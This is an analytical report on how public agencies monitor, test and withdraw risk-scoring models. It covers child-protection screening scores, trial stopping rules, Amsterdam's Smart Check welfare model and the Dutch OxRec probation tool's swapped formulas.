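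The team also tested whether children with higher scores were investigated more often and found no significant association. This test is weak evidence about reliance. Its margin of error is so wide that the odds of investigation for a child scoring 20 could have been three times those for a child scoring 1, or less than a fifth of them. Even an association would not have proved reliance, because a long family history can raise both the score and a caseworker's concern.

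The transcripts are better evidence, though they come from one county in the tool's early days, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Douglas County's teams had already reached a decision when they saw the score, which may be why the transcripts contain so few changed decisions. In the Colorado trial, teams saw the score after someone had read out the allegation but before they deliberated, so it had more chance to influence the discussion.

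### A score for the morning teams

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another county, a large one in the western United States that introduced a score in December 2021. Because of a technical limit in the software, teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which created something close to an experiment. If teams had handled similar reports in similar ways at both kinds of meeting, the afternoon decisions would show what staff did without the score.

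After adjusting for differences between reports, the study found that the investigation rate for low-risk and medium-risk children was about nine percentage points lower when teams used the tool. The rate for very-high-risk children hardly changed. This is roughly the reverse of the pattern in Douglas County, where both changed decisions followed high scores.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences design using about 130,000 records, but according to the limitations section, the researchers could not use that design because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning from afternoon meetings before the launch. They therefore cannot separate the tool's effect from any lasting difference between morning and afternoon meetings. The main regressions use only 6,845 records.

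The direction of the overall result also depends on the sample. Among 12,243 records from after the launch, teams investigated 46% of children when they used the tool and 39% when they did not. In the 6,845 records, the unadjusted rate was six percentage points lower with the tool. In the study's most fully adjusted model, very-low-risk children were six percentage points more likely to get a formal investigation when teams used the tool, even though the study concludes that the tool led teams to give lower-risk families a less intrusive kind of assessment.

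A separate test compared children with scores just above and just below the boundaries between the five coloured risk categories. The investigation rate rose sharply at the boundary between orange (high) and red (very high), unexpectedly fell at the lowest boundary, and showed no clear change at the other two. The rise at red fits the Douglas County finding that staff notice extreme scores, but with four boundaries tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

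Haim and Vaithianathan report that the tool's effects faded even as teams used it more. They suggest that staff had either learned from it or come to disregard it. An agency could find out which by hiding some scores at random, then comparing decisions made with and without the score to those from before the launch. Under either explanation, decisions with and without the score will be similar. They will differ from the earlier decisions if staff have learned from the tool, but resemble them if staff disregard it.

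The researchers suggest that agencies could presume high-scoring reports need investigation unless a team gives reasons for an override. Rhema Vaithianathan leads the group that built the Douglas County tool and the one in the Colorado trial, so she has an interest in agencies using such scores more. The proposal may still be right, but this study gives it little support, since the researchers found no clear benefit from the tool for high-risk children.

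### When the screen showed the wrong score

In Allegheny County, staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-scoring reports. The software flagged a report if a child's predicted risk of placement in care was 18 or more out of 20. A software fault then created an accidental test of whether staff would catch errors. Some live database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none.

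*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw between August 2016 and December 2017 with the correct scores, which were calculated afterwards. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The table shows what staff did when a score was further off.

| Displayed to staff | Correct result | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | All flagged reports, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
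| Flag | No flag | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 | Higher score | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | Same or lower score | About 30% |

Staff often investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, and the investigators usually agreed that there was a problem. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. Staff were somewhat less likely to investigate wrongly flagged reports, but they still investigated more than half of them.

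These results do not prove that staff recognised the errors. The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalysed the fault in a later paper, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022), and warned that it had not affected reports at random. A false zero makes no difference to the score of a family with no history, so the underestimated scores would have been concentrated among families with long histories. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of investigation were about 70% higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was right. If staff had simply corrected for the error, the odds would have been equal. The reports with underestimated scores were probably more worrying in ways that the model could not capture, and staff may have responded to that without suspecting that the score was wrong.

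The later paper also found signs of automation bias, a tendency to follow a recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong. A false flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation. It also cut by about three-quarters the odds that investigators would find reason to offer services or reopen a case. Neither estimate met the 1% significance threshold the researchers set, and they describe the bias as slight. Still, some families were probably investigated because of a database error.

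Officials sometimes catch one kind of error more than another. Fogliato and colleagues describe an earlier study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that contained human mistakes. The judges became more lenient when the recommended sentence for a violent offence was too short, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too long. An agency that tests whether its staff catch errors should therefore include both scores that are too low and scores that are too high.

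The Allegheny studies are less reliable on how much the score changed decisions overall. Among reports that deserved a flag, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the rise to the tool because they saw no change in the county's policies at the time. But the new screening rules that Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe took effect when the tool launched.

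Staff could correct individual decisions without finding the fault, which the county discovered only some time after the launch. They saw a score without the facts behind it, so they could not see a false zero among those facts. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the facts might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded staff that they no longer needed to open the original records.

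### An agency can depend on scores that its staff distrust

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the Allegheny staff could still look up the correct records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. An agency can lose both advantages even if individual officials' trust in the score doesn't change.

Suppose the family-support agency's caseworkers used to read all 50 files each month, which took 33 hours at 40 minutes a file. After the launch, they read only the 15 files with the highest scores, which takes ten hours, and the agency moves the spare staff elsewhere. The caseworkers choose the same ten families from those 15 whether or not they see the scores, so measured reliance is zero, even though the agency depends completely on the scores to determine which 35 files go unread. If it had to withdraw the scores, it would have less than a third of the staff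 time it needs for the fallback procedure.

Skills can disappear more gradually, through staff turnover. If a fifth of caseworkers leave every year, then by the time the first three-year outcomes arrive, about half the staff will never have worked without scores. The new caseworkers may be as sceptical as the old ones, but they will have had less practice at piecing together a family's history. Nobody knows whether they would have handled the Allegheny fault as well as the experienced staff did, a question De-Arteaga and colleagues raise themselves.

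The agency can also come to base its procedures on the score. It might set its budget by the number of families above the threshold, or train schools and doctors to send only the details the model uses. Letting caseworkers override the score would not undo either change.

Comparing decisions made with and without the score cannot detect this kind of dependence. The agency has to track other things, such as how many files nobody opens, how many caseworkers have recently decided cases without a score, and how many hours it would take to decide a month's cases without one.

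### Human review after staff cuts

Staff cuts make the problem worse. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Will reports that he was talking about AI agents in government IT, not risk scores. Rojas wanted agents to have minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only where an agency had sound risk management and had analysed its networks. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

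One official's remark is not evidence of how agencies review risk scores. But if an agency has too few people to review a model's output, requiring a person to approve every decision will not fix the shortage. The controls that Rojas described would not make up for it either. Restricting a system's network access can limit the damage from a security failure, but it would not help staff notice that a family's score is wrong because the database has lost the family's history.

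Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations a month, and 40 of them are seriously wrong. Staff open the original records for every case and catch 60% of the errors, or 24. After cuts, they have time to open the records for only a quarter of the cases, and they approve the rest unread. They now catch six errors and approve the other 34. If staff override only the errors they find, the share of recommendations they follow rises from 97.6% to 99.4%, and a manager could wrongly conclude that the model has improved and staff trust it more.

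An agency that counts on human review as a safeguard should therefore check that the review happens. Its software can log whether staff opened the records and how long they spent on them. In training, the agency can give staff past cases with some scores set too high and others too low, and count how many errors they catch. Both checks would also show how much protection the agency loses when it cuts staff.

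If the agency can't review every case carefully, it could carefully review a random sample. In the example, checking 50 of the 1,000 recommendations this way each month would give the agency about a 70% chance of catching at least one error. That could reveal a widespread fault, but on average the agency would catch only about one of the 40 errors.

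## When should an agency stop using the scores?

A model can make 40 serious errors a month and still be better than the procedure it replaced. An agency thinking of withdrawing its scores should therefore compare them with the procedure it would use instead, not with a perfect model.

In the family-support agency, about five of the 50 families referred each month would later have a child in foster care. Suppose the ten highest-scoring families used to include 2.5 of those five on average, and drift has cut this to 1.8. If caseworkers choosing ten families without scores would reach only 1.5, withdrawing the scores would mean missing three or four more of these families a year. If they would reach 2.2, the agency should withdraw the scores. Reaching a family does not guarantee helping it, so an agency with trial results should compare outcomes instead.

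The agency has to compare using the scores with using the fallback procedure as staff would carry it out today. Staff may do this less well than they did before the launch. If so, the agency might have to rebuild the procedure before it can safely return to it.

### Responses short of ending use

The quickest response is to suspend the scores and decide every case by the fallback procedure while staff look for the cause of the problem. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, similarly distinguish pausing enrolment to find out whether a drug caused an injury from ending the trial. A suspension needs a review date, or it can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

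Rolling back to an earlier version fixes a fault introduced by an update, but not one caused by a change in the referral database, because the earlier version reads the same database.

Recalibration corrects the level of the scores without changing their order. If every family's odds of a placement have doubled, a score of 12% becomes 21%, which is above the 20% threshold. More families then qualify for the same ten places, so the agency has to raise the threshold or find more support workers. It should recalibrate on families whose caseworkers did not see the score, to avoid mistaking successful help for low risk.

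In Xu's mortgage study, the team recalibrates if the level of early repayments moves outside its tolerance, and reviews the relationship between scores and outcomes if the slope falls below its boundary. Xu estimated the slope at 0.759 from data for 2001 to 2003, then set the boundary at 0.646 by subtracting a tolerance of 0.10 from the lower end of the confidence interval. Xu registered the tolerance before downloading the loan records, so the results could not influence it.

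The agency can also restrict the scores to cases where it has reason to trust them. For example, it could stop scoring families who moved to the town within the past year, because its database lacks their earlier history. Or it can hide all the scores while the model keeps producing them, which is in effect a new silent run. Hiding them for a random half of families is more informative, because the agency can then compare the two halves.

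### Matching the response to the trigger

With no official thresholds to copy, the family-support agency has to write its own rules. These would be a reasonable start.

| Trigger | Evidence needed | Response | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data fault | A confirmed error that moves families across the threshold | Suspend the affected scores, or roll back if an update caused it | Same day |
| Lost calibration | An alarm among held-out families, or far too many early placements | Recalibrate if the ranking still holds, otherwise hide the scores | Within a month |
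| Harm to a group | A known cause, or a gap in errors or outcomes that chance is unlikely to explain | Stop using the scores for the affected cases and read those files in full | Within days if the cause is known, otherwise within a month |
| No effect on decisions | Randomly hidden scores make no difference to how many families get places or which ones | Change how staff receive the scores, or end their use | At the next yearly review |
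| Worse outcomes | A trial result that crosses the boundary for harm | Hide the scores from all staff | Within days of the committee's advice |
| Loss of legal basis | A court ruling, a change in the law or a lawyer's confirmation | End the use that is no longer lawful | At once, or by the date the law sets |

An agency can sometimes establish harm to a group in less than three years. Suppose an audit finds that the software failed to match earlier referrals for 12 of 20 families with transliterated names, compared with 10 of 100 other families. The failed matches clearly make the first group's scores too low, so the agency can act without waiting for placements.

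The agency should interpret the evidence on decisions with more care, because a score can change which cases officials choose without changing how many they choose, as seems to have happened in Colorado. It should also check that it does not depend on the scores to decide which files caseworkers read.

### Looking at the results before a trial ends

Worse outcomes are the hardest trigger to judge, because an agency that checks its results repeatedly will eventually see a difference due to chance. Interim analyses, which are planned comparisons of the groups while a trial is still under way, carry this risk. If the score has no effect, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Five equally spaced tests, each at that level, have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance would be 23% if the tests used separate data, but each test in a trial includes the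 data from the earlier ones.

Each extra look at the data raises the false-alarm rate unless the significance threshold is adjusted. Klim McPherson calculated in 1974 that ten unadjusted looks raise the rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look would bring it back to 5% (*Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, James Lind Library). The simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* gave rates above 8% for two looks and about 11% for four.

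Ciolino and colleagues simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. When each group had 143 people, 45 had succeeded in one and 29 in the other, a difference of 11 percentage points with a p-value of 0.042. A team that stopped the trial then would have wrongly reported that the treatment worked. At the end of the trial, the gap was still 16 people, but that was 4.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.21.

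Group-sequential designs prevent this by setting a stricter threshold at each look, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at about 5%. The table shows the p-value needed to stop under three common methods for five equally spaced looks.

| Look | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
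| 4 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 (final) | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.041 |

Pocock's method makes it easiest to stop at the first look, but it requires a p-value of 0.016 or lower at the final one. The other two methods require very strong evidence early on and keep the final threshold near the usual 0.05. An agency whose outcomes arrive irregularly can use an alpha-spending function, which sets each threshold according to the share of planned outcomes that have come in.

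### Futility rules and monitoring committees

A trial can also stop because it is unlikely to show a benefit. The usual measure is conditional power, the chance of a significant result at the end, given the data so far and an assumption about the cases still to come. According to Ciolino and colleagues, researchers typically call a trial futile if conditional power falls below 10 or 20%. They give the example of SHINE, a trial of intensive blood-sugar control after a stroke, which stopped for futility after its fourth interim analysis, with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled. In the final results, 20.5% of patients under intensive control had a good outcome, compared with 21.6% under standard care.

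A futility rule can go wrong if it combines cases that differ. Wittes (2022), in *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines*, describes a monitoring committee that strictly followed very rigid rules in two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. One trial was showing benefit and the other harm, but their pooled data met the criterion for futility. Such cases are a reason to treat futility rules as advice. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), an international draft guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration published for comment, recommends rules that a trial's monitors can override.

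Those monitors usually form an independent committee. During the trial, only they and a statistician see results by group. The FDA draft warns that investigators and participants who learn of a weak early result may mistake it for reliable evidence of no effect. If caseworkers in the family-support agency heard that the first 300 families had not benefited, they might stop reading the scores, and the trial would then be testing a tool that nobody used. The agency's committee could include a statistician and a child-protection manager from another town, along with a representative of families. The developer should not be a member.

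A committee also has to consider more than a p-value. Researchers quoted in the online guide Rethinking Clinical Trials say that decisions about a new public programme depend on the size of the benefit, the cost and competing priorities. The evidence for a benefit can be statistically convincing long before anyone knows whether the benefit is large enough to justify the cost.

### A lower bar for harm

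Medical trials often require stronger evidence to stop for benefit than to stop for harm. If an agency wrongly concludes that its score helps, it will probably show the score to everyone and lose the comparison group it could have used to find the mistake. If it wrongly concludes that the score does harm, it loses a benefit it had not yet established, but it can test the score again. Stopping early for benefit also tends to exaggerate the effect, because a trial is most likely to stop when chance has made the results look unusually good.

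Suppose 450 families in each group have complete outcomes, with 62 placements in the score group and 45 in the other. The p-value is about 0.08, and none of the methods in the table would stop the trial at any look. A committee could still reasonably advise hiding the scores, since any harm from waiting for certainty would fall on the families now being referred. It should first check hospital admissions, because the extra placements may mean support workers are finding children who were already in danger.

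A lower bar for stopping leads to more false alarms. If an agency checks the results five times and stops whenever the one-sided p-value for harm is 0.05 or lower, it would stop a trial of a score with no effect more than one time in ten. This is another reason to hide the scores at first instead of scrapping the model.

### Why a long delay defeats early stopping

Interim analyses protect people only if the results arrive while the trial is still enrolling. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after a stroke. The trial measured disability at 90 days and stopped early because the procedure showed a benefit, when 174 of the planned 690 patients had completed their follow-up. By then the researchers had enrolled 221 patients, so the decision to stop lacked results from only 47 of them.

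The expected number of these "pipeline" participants is the recruitment rate multiplied by the outcome delay. Mukherjee, Grayling and Wason (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of outcome delay*, calculate that a trial loses at least half its expected saving in participants to the pipeline if the delay is more than a quarter of the recruitment period. *Evaluating Efficiency of Platform Trials Under Delayed Outcomes Using Treatment Throughput* (2026) also finds a severe loss in trials that test several treatments at once.

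Mukherjee and colleagues give the example of a schizophrenia trial with seven months of recruitment and an outcome measured at about six months. The first of three analyses with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries would use the results of 74 patients. By the time those results were in, the trial would have recruited the other 146, so stopping would not reduce the number of patients recruited. A trial with no interim analysis would have needed 214 patients instead of 220.

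The family-support agency would be in the same position. Its trial would take three years to enrol 1,800 families, and the outcomes of the first 600 would be complete a year after enrolment ended. An interim analysis would then come too late to change how the agency treated anyone in the trial. It could still give the agency an answer two years early, which matters if the agency must decide how to treat later families. Pausing enrolment after 600 families would avoid the pipeline problem, but the agency would then wait three years before enrolling the next family, perhaps under quite different conditions.

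### An outcome-based rule in the Swiss trial

The Swiss trial of GeoMatch had a delay of 36 months and a recruitment period of about 41, almost the same ratio as the schizophrenia trial, so a stopping rule based on the main outcome could have done very little. Bansak and colleagues report no interim analysis. Researchers should explain any interim analyses and stopping guidelines, according to item 16b of the reporting guideline in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025).

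The refugees placed in January 2020 completed their 36 months at the end of January 2023, five months before recruitment ended on 30 June. An interim analysis during those five months could have used only the cases from January to March 2020. The authority made no trial placements in April and May 2020, during the first lockdown, and anyone placed in June 2020 completed the 36 months only on the last day of recruitment. Only 291 of the 2,000 cases came from 2020.

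The researchers had not yet received any linked employment data when they registered their plan on 9 March. Even if the authority had stopped using the scores on 1 February, it would have changed the procedure for at most about 260 of the 516 GeoMatch cases placed in 2023. The estimated effect for that year's cases was positive and statistically significant, so stopping would probably have reduced employment among these refugees.

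Even if a committee had had complete outcomes for all 291 cases from 2020, and they showed an effect of exactly zero, its decision would have depended on a guess about whether the labour market would recover. If it assumed that the remaining cases would also show no effect, conditional power would have been about 2%, low enough to stop under a standard futility rule. If it assumed that they would show the 2.2-point gain the full trial eventually found, conditional power would have been about 40%.

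Waiting until the end of 2024 would not have helped much. Outcomes were complete by then for all 788 cases placed in 2020 and 2021, and the published figures imply an effect of about −0.7 points for them, with an interval from roughly −4 to +3. An authority still using the tool might well have dropped it then, a year before outcomes were complete for the 2022 placements, which did show a gain.

As with aducanumab, the average would have hidden a difference between groups of cases. An agency can avoid this by deciding in advance which cases to analyse separately, such as those whose first year overlaps with a national emergency. Without such a rule, it could explain away any bad result by calling the period unusual.

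### What this implies for earlier signals

To protect people during a trial with such a long delay, a stopping rule must use something that happens sooner. But the Swiss gain appeared only after the first year, so a rule requiring higher employment at 12 months would have stopped the use of GeoMatch in the period when it worked best.

The authority had one early warning that required no outcome data. In March 2020 everyone knew that restaurants, a main source of first jobs for refugees, had closed. Suspending the tool then would have been reasonable and would have made no measurable difference to the main outcome. But among refugees placed in 2020 and 2021, employment by the 36th month seems to have been higher with GeoMatch, so even if the authority had judged the economy correctly, a suspension might have left some of them without a job.

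An early sign of a data fault or an unexpected rise in injuries can justify suspending a score. The lack of an early benefit is a poor reason to stop using it, unless past records show that a real benefit would have appeared by then. Bansak and colleagues recommend that future trials test earlier outcomes as proxies so that models can be updated faster. A proxy might be good enough for updating a model but too weak to justify ending its use, because a developer can reverse a poor update within months.

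### Doubt when people cannot opt out

How much doubt should lead an agency to stop is partly a moral question. Patients can usually leave a drug trial, but the refugees in the Swiss trial did not know they were in one, and the law made it hard for them to move to another canton. Arguably, an agency that imposes a new risk on people who cannot refuse it should have to show that the risk is acceptable, and should stop if it can't. The members of Congress who wanted the FAA to pause its airspace tool until it answered their questions took a similar position.

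The opposing argument is that stopping doesn't give people a choice either. Without GeoMatch, the refugees would have been assigned to a canton more or less at random, and that assignment would have been just as binding. The older practice may also be unsafe. Without scores, staff in Douglas County turned away many high-risk children, some of whom later entered care.

An older practice can have merits that an outcome measure doesn't capture. A random draw within quotas is easy to explain. It uses nationality only to spread each group across the cantons, not to predict who will find work, and a refugee who ends up in a bad canton is there by chance. Someone who values these merits could accept lower employment to keep them.

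Much of the disagreement is about how heavily to weigh harm from a new tool against harm that the old practice fails to prevent. Suppose an agency thinks its score has a one-in-five chance of causing 20 extra foster placements per 1,000 families and a four-in-five chance of preventing ten. On average the score causes four placements and prevents eight, so the agency should keep it if it weighs both kinds equally. If a placement the score causes counts twice as much as one it prevents, the expected harm equals the expected benefit. If it counts three times as much, the agency should stop using the score.

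The case for suspending a score because of a doubt is strongest when the agency can resolve the doubt quickly. Suspending it for a week to check the data does little harm, even if the score turns out to be sound. Doubt about whether a score helps may last for years, and withdrawing the score completely would end the comparison that could resolve the doubt. Hiding the score from staff in a random half of cases limits the possible harm and lets the agency continue collecting evidence.

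People in either half would still have no say, but an agency can sometimes let them opt out. The Swiss authority could have written to refugees before assigning them to a group and let anyone who objected have a randomly drawn canton outside the trial. The trial would still have been blinded, because those who stayed in would not have known which procedure chose their canton. But it would have been smaller, and its results might not apply to the refugees who declined.

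## What happened when public bodies withdrew a model?

Amsterdam prepared a welfare model with unusual care and withdrew it after one summer of live use. The model, Smart Check, picked out applications for social assistance that an investigator should examine. Investigators can ask for bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes, and an investigation can delay payments that people badly need. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures a city official gave reporters for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

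Amsterdam had reason to be careful because Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in the childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-profiling algorithm played a part. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

### Whom the first version wrongly flagged

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It sent every application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. The model predicted whether city staff would judge an application worth investigating. The city admitted that these judgements were partly subjective, but it did not have to wait years for them.

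Before the launch, the model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged. This was in effect a silent run, with no consequences for the applicants. It showed that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse, a group of investigative journalists, wrote its own tests, which the city ran on the confidential data.

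How unfair a model looks depends on the measure. The table shows Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 flags | 40 | 33 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants not worth investigating | 26 | 44 |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. The city decided to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged per 100 applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

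The city did this by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse for cases that had not been worth investigating. This weakened the link in the data between a non-Western background and problems, and the gap almost disappeared in the retrained model.

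The correction widened other gaps. If, for example, it cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants from 18 to 14 per 100, and correct ones from 35 to 33, 30% of their flags would be wrong, compared with 40% for Dutch applicants. That gap would have grown from seven points to ten. Lighthouse found a shift of this kind, and the correction also widened the gap between parents and other applicants. When the true rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can give equal results for them on all these measures.

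The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the original model's pattern. Internal tests suggested the corrected model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, remained opposed. It persuaded the city to drop age and some other features, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that profiling every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

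### The summer of 2023

The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time it was biased in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and according to Lighthouse the investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem.

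The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low for ordinary applicants. Raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse does not claim to know the cause.

The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to the project page on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since more investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives, though they may use different baselines. Lighthouse points out that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city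 had no current caseworker selections to compare with the model's. If caseworkers had selected from a random half of the applications, the city could have found out within months which method worked better.

"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the pilot's results on bias. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative difference of 22%. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. A trial would need about 3,200 people of each sex, four times the pilot's number of applications, to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have been roughly enough.

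### Who ended the pilot, and when

In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights researcher who had advised the city, recommended stopping the pilot. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to end the pilot because the city could not be certain it would prevent unintended discrimination. On 17 April 2024 the council agreed.

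Published end dates differ because they refer to different events. The public register gives September 2023, which was after the pilot had finished scoring applications. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives autumn 2024, almost certainly a mistake for 2023, because it also describes the date as nearly a year after reporting that began in January 2023.

The alderman's condition was very strict, because no pilot of any size can prove that a model never discriminates. A usable rule would set the largest gap the city could accept and the number of cases needed to measure it. The city then went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, the same direction of bias that Lighthouse found in the pilot. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but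 had postponed it several times by mid-2025, so the public could not tell whether applicants were better off after the withdrawal.

### What officials and critics learned from it

The people involved drew different lessons. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again, and wondered whether it had started with too complicated a system. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, was uneasy about returning to a process that had its own biases. The consultant Jiahao Chen asked why we hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents.

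De Zwart thinks the city used every recommended safeguard on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He argued that correcting the model for nationality would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes, and that nobody can test every such combination. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to assistance but have not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green council member, objected that the council had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. She also asked what else the city could have done with the money. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

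Berkers and Chen are right that the caseworkers deserved the same scrutiny as the model, and de Zwart's point about combinations of characteristics applies to the caseworkers too. But Chen's question does not address the Participation Council's objection. Someone who thinks it is wrong to profile every applicant to find a few irregularities would still object to a model that was fairer than the caseworkers. More testing could have settled the dispute about bias, but not the dispute about whether such profiling is acceptable.

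Residents could have learned little of this from Smart Check's entry in the national register of algorithms, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. The entry lists the model as out of use. But after an update in September 2025, almost two years after the alderman's decision, it still included the city's claims, written before the pilot, that the model treated most groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff.

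### A probation tool with two formulas swapped

Amsterdam withdrew its model because of its pilot results, but the Dutch probation service used a faulty model, OxRec, for more than seven years, starting in 2018. The service's three organisations advise prosecutors, courts and prisons on suspects and offenders, and they used OxRec to help estimate whether a person would reoffend within two years. The tool uses 13 characteristics to place each person in a low, medium or high risk category.

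In 2025 the Dutch justice inspectorate compared the probation service's software with the published model. Its report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), describes three faults. The programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made prisoners' scores too low and non-prisoners' scores too high. They had also treated anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner, but the swap happened to cancel out this mistake. Finally, they had entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowered the scores of people with such problems. The inspectors saw in the software's version history that all three faults dated from the launch.

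A simulation ran every combination of inputs through the faulty and the correct versions. For reoffending of any kind, the faulty version underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and overestimated it in the rest, by 6.2 points. The two versions gave different risk categories in about 21% of combinations for reoffending of any kind and about 6% for violent reoffending. A press release, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds the 21% up to about a quarter. The shares among real suspects could be higher or lower, because some combinations are much more common than others.

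Staff had little chance of noticing the swap. According to the inspectorate, they often never learn whether the people they assess reoffend, and their training did not explain OxRec well enough for them to judge when it was less reliable. They heard on an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin. A programmer could have found the swap before launch by working out a few cases by hand from the published formulas. Comparing predictions with outcomes two years later would probably have revealed it too, because the errors ran in opposite directions for prisoners and everyone else.

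### Seven months from warning to pause

The inspectorate told the probation organisations' boards about its first findings in July 2025. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but did not pause OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report went to parliament. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) says the organisations decided on the pause themselves, after consulting the prosecution service, the courts and the prison service. During the pause, staff rely on a structured questionnaire and their own judgement, with checks such as a colleague's review of the advice.

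When asked why this had taken so long, State Secretary van Bruggen (2026) replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that the change affected many employees and that an earlier pause would not have been responsible. This is understandable, since OxRec was a compulsory part of every advisory report. But the reply also means that the service had no fallback procedure ready and that, until it corrected the formulas, it kept showing staff scores its managers knew were wrong. Hiding the scores of the people affected would have been a sensible first step.

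The service intends to bring OxRec back once it has verified the software and investigated whether two of the model's features, income and a neighbourhood score, lead to discrimination. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, warned in 2020 that the tool could lead to ethnic profiling, but the service concluded that there was no discrimination and took no action. The state secretary's answers include no plan to compare advice given with and without OxRec, although the pause offers a good opportunity to do so.

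### Other reasons to stop, and one reason to hesitate

The municipality of Nissewaard stopped using a programme for detecting welfare fraud after the research institute TNO found that it gave different results for the same input, according to an answer to a parliamentary question (Tweede Kamer, 2021). TNO also found it hard to check whether the supplier had met the legal requirements. An agency can test whether a model gives the same score for the same input without any outcome data. If the scores differ, the agency has no basis for choosing between them until someone has explained the difference.

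Simple models can also discriminate. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency used a basic set of rules to decide whose grants to check. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the rules contributed to indirect discrimination. The government apologised in March 2024.

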